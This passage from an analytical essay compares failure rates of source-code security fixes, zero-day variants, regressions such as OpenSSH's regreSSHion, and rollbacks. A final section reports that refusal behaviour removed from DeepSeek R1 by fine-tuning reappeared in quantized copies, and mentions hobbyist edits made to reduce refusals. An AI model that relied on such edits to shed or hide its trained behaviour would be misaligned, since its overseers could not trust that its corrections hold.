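Nobody has published a comparable survey of binary patches, but researchers have examined thousands of fixes by developers who had the source code. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations.

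Yin and colleagues also report that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files in question. Most people who patch a binary are in the same position. The 27% figure alone doesn't show that newcomers make more mistakes, because that would also require knowing what share of the correct fixes came from newcomers.

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined only security fixes. From a public database, they collected 4,080 changes that fixed 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, and looked for vulnerabilities that needed more than one change. They excluded those where developers made all the changes within a day, because these were probably one fix delivered in pieces. That left 440 vulnerabilities, 14.2% of the total.

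They read the changes for a random 50 of the 440. In 26 cases, the first fix had left part of the security hole open. In 17, it had introduced a new error, and four of these cases had both problems. The estimates for all the vulnerabilities are therefore

14.2% × 26/50 ≈ 7% incomplete

14.2% × 17/50 ≈ 5% harmful

Both figures are based on 50 cases, so from sampling error alone the first could be about 5.5% to 9% and the second about 3% to 7%. The true rates are probably higher than the estimates. Li and Paxson could find a later correction only if the database listed it or its description mentioned the original fix or the vulnerability's number, and some recent fixes may have had faults that nobody had noticed yet.

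Developers typically took 33 days to correct a fix that had broken something, but about six months to complete one that had left a hole open. A likely reason is that users complain when a feature stops working, while an open hole has no symptoms until someone attacks it or looks for it. A lack of complaints after a patch is therefore better evidence that the patch had no side effects than that it removed the flaw.

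*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of such incomplete fixes. The visible symptoms of a crash misled some developers, some didn't check similar modules for the same mistake, and some introduced a new error while fixing the old one. The second cause, which fits Equation Editor, is the easiest to look for automatically. A search for code resembling previously fixed code found one new case and one hidden case in the kernel.

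### Attacks on flaws that vendors had already patched

Attackers look for what a patch missed, so their exploits are another kind of evidence. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, keeps a record of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. Maddie Stone, who worked on the record, checked how many of the zero-days were variants of flaws already public or patched.

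In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) says a patch should be both correct, leaving no way to exploit the flaw it addresses, and comprehensive, applying the repair everywhere it is needed. Stone often saw vendors block only the route used in the attack they had been shown, leaving others open.

| Period | Zero-days found in use | Variants of earlier flaws |
|---|---|---|
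| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

The third row, from Stone's *The ups and downs of 0-days* (2023), is the newest count of variants here. The numbers are too small to establish a trend. Google has continued to count zero-days, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025 but doesn't give the share that were variants.

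Some of the failed patches contained small mistakes. In a 2022 case, Apple had tried to fix an overflow on the iPhone by checking that a size wasn't too large, but not that it wasn't too small (Stone, 2022, describes this and the other cases from that year). The array in Wu and colleagues' example had the same problem with negative positions. FreeType, a library that draws fonts, had received a check in 2014 that rejected oversized images. The check looked correct on its own, but it ran after the library had shortened the numbers for width and height, so an oversized image could pass. After attackers exploited a related flaw in 2020, the developers moved the check earlier and applied it to the original numbers.

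Over about two years, the same attackers exploited four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine. One of Microsoft's patches during this period didn't stop even the attack it was meant for, and Microsoft had to issue another patch two months later. Running the known attack against the patched program would have revealed the failure immediately.

Stone's percentages are shares of attacks, so they don't give the failure rate of patches. Suppose vendors fix 20,000 flaws in a year and attackers get around 17 of the fixes. That is under 0.1% of the fixes, even if the 17 make up 41% of the zero-days found that year. The true rate of incomplete fixes is surely higher, because attackers have no use for most flaws and investigators don't detect every attack. Li and Paxson's 7% is a better guide to how often a security fix is incomplete. Stone's figures show that attackers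 find some incomplete fixes worth exploiting.

### What fixes made in source code imply for binaries

Most of the fixes in these surveys came from developers who had the source code, and all of Li and Paxson's came from open-source projects. The surveys' failure rates can't be assumed to apply to patches made without source code.

Incomplete fixes are probably at least as common in binaries. They happen mainly because people misunderstand the flaw or miss its other occurrences, and both mistakes are easier to make in machine code. A developer can search source code for every use of a risky function by name, but a stripped binary has no names to search for. However, binary editors can often start from someone else's published repair, as in the tests of SCRIBE and Match & Mend.

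The comparison is less clear for side effects. A binary patch leaves most of the file untouched, but the person making it has no compiler to flag a caller they forgot to update. Security fixes in source code are also small. Li and Paxson found that a typical one changed 7 lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and that 59% stayed within one function. About one in twenty security fixes still broke something.

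People who patch binaries choose which flaws to patch, and they may attempt only the simple ones. That would lower their failure rate without making the method safer. Microsoft, for example, patched Equation Editor's binary once, then deleted the program after receiving reports of eight more flaws.

### The OpenSSH fix that lasted 14 years

A later code change can undo a complete fix. In 2006, developers fixed a serious flaw in OpenSSH, the program that administrators commonly use to log in to remote servers. The flaw was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two events happen with unlucky timing. In October 2020, a change to the code accidentally removed a part that the fix needed, and the flaw returned.

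Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) identified the new flaw as a regression of the old one, as did Solar Designer (2024) in *Re: Announce: OpenSSH 9.8 released*, a message to a security mailing list. The flaw affected versions 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 (OpenSSH, 2024) and could let someone without an account take full control of a server. The developers released the repair on 1 July 2024, nearly four years after the accidental change.

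Qualys searched the internet and found more than 14 million servers that might have been vulnerable. Among its own customers, it counted about 700,000 vulnerable servers, or 31% of those running OpenSSH and reachable from the internet. Qualys sells products that find such servers, but the evidence for the flaw doesn't depend on the company's claims.

OpenSSH's developers had the source code and its full history, and their program is among the most closely examined. A test for the old flaw might have caught the mistake, but code with a race condition can pass the same test many times before failing. The 39% failure rate that Yin and colleagues found for fixes to concurrency bugs suggests that such bugs are hard to fix even when a developer is working on them directly. OpenBSD, for which OpenSSH was first written, was unaffected because its developers had added a safer mechanism in 2001 that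 made this kind of mistake harmless.

Operators who couldn't install the repair could instead change one line in a settings file to switch off the time limit for logging in. This prevented a takeover but made it easier to block the server by using up all its connections.

Stone found two more reversions among the zero-days of early 2022. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, in 2013 but undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022. The other was a Windows fix that regressed within about a year. All these fixes disappeared even though they were in the source code, and a patch that exists only in the binary can disappear without anyone making a mistake.

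### An updater that removed earlier fixes

In the OpenSSH and WebKit cases, someone changed the code that contained the fix, but a flaw in Windows removed fixes without any such change. In September 2024, Microsoft disclosed that the software that installs Windows updates had rolled back earlier security fixes for some optional components (CVE-2024-43491). The flaw affected the original 2015 release of Windows 10, which Microsoft still supported for certain business customers and specialised devices.

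Computers lost the fixes if they had installed a security update released between March and August 2024 and had any of the affected components switched on. The updater mishandled the new updates' version numbers and returned those components to their original, unrepaired state. Attackers had already exploited some of the flaws that came back, although Microsoft knew of no attack that had used the rollback.

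An administrator who installed every update on time was worse off, at least for those components, than one who had stopped in February. Confirming that the updates were installed wouldn't have revealed the problem, and the administrator would have had to examine the component files or repeat the tests for the old flaws to find it.

### Processor updates that caused reboots

Intel's microcode updates of January 2018 had the side effect of making some computers reboot more often than they should. Microcode consists of low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out a program's machine code, and the manufacturer can replace some of them after sale. Intel issued the updates to protect against Spectre, a group of flaws through which one program could obtain another's secret data.

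Intel first acknowledged the problem in its Broadwell and Haswell processors, and later found similar behaviour in several other generations of processor. On 22 January, it told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the current versions while it prepared new ones. A few days later, Microsoft released a Windows update that switched off the protection causing the trouble. For a time, owners of the affected machines had to either leave a known flaw unfixed or use an unreliable computer.

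Intel had designed these processors and had all their documentation, so a general lack of knowledge about the system can't explain the failure. The updates also had to work on many models, with many operating systems and kinds of workload. Laboratory tests can easily miss a fault that appears on one machine in a thousand, yet such a fault can still affect many customers. Intel could at least withdraw the update. An operator who patches an old controller by hand should keep the original file so that they can also undo the change.

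### Weight edits in released models

Far less is public about edits to neural networks. Evidence that a company has used ROME, MEMIT or a similar formula on a model in service is hard to find. Companies that run their own models can correct a wrong answer more easily in other ways, for example by adding an instruction to every prompt, filtering the output or supplying a document with the right information. They also replace their models often and rarely explain what changed in the weights. Hobbyists share many edited copies of open models, usually altered to refuse fewer requests, but seldom publish thorough tests of what else changed.

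R1 1776 is the best-known released model whose makers set out to remove one kind of behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, which avoided subjects censored by the Chinese government or repeated official positions on them. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released the weights of a version it had trained further to answer questions on those subjects. Perplexity reported that the new model answered them and kept R1's ability in mathematics and reasoning.

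This was fine-tuning on a large set of examples, so it is weak evidence about edits computed by formula, but it is still useful because outsiders could test the result. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, using a program to search for subjects the model would refuse to discuss. At full precision, the fine-tuning had largely worked. In a quantized copy, they found that refusals matching the Chinese government's positions had returned.

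The finding agrees with Zhang and colleagues' laboratory results on rounding after unlearning. Here, too, the original behaviour seems to have remained in the weights after the training meant to remove it. But the case covers only one model and one group of related topics, and a few refusals don't show that all the censorship returned. It is also unclear whether rounding cancelled the new training directly or weakened the model in some other way.

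Many people who download a model of this size run it in quantized form, and they couldn't predict how their copies would behave from Perplexity's tests of the full-precision model. Before releasing edited weights, a developer can quantize them in the common ways and repeat the tests on each version.

One model isn't enough to estimate a failure rate for deployed weight edits. It also provides no evidence of how long such edits last through repeated fine-tuning or how often they damage answers on nearby subjects. The only substantial evidence on those questions comes from the controlled tests, most of which used models much smaller than R1.

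### Why known cases include so many failures

People are more likely to write about edits that fail than edits that work, so public reports can make failure look more common than it is. Suppose engineers make 1,000 edits and 50 fail. If half the failures but only one in a hundred successes lead to a public report, readers will see 25 failures and about 10 successes, and might conclude that 71% of edits fail when the true figure is 5%.

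Every case here was selected in a similar way. Equation Editor became known because it was a famous company's product and the patch was unusually skilful, and researchers then examined it much more closely than most programs of its age. OpenSSH drew attention because it runs on millions of servers. The commenter claimed to have patched old programs at Microsoft many times, and most of those patches presumably worked well enough that nobody outside the company discussed them.

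Surveys reduce this bias by starting from a list of fixes rather than a list of disasters, so Li and Paxson's rates deserve more weight than a collection of striking examples. But Li and Paxson could count only the failures that someone had noticed and recorded. An incomplete patch in an abandoned factory controller, or a fact that returns in a customer's private copy of an edited model, may never be found because nobody is looking for it.
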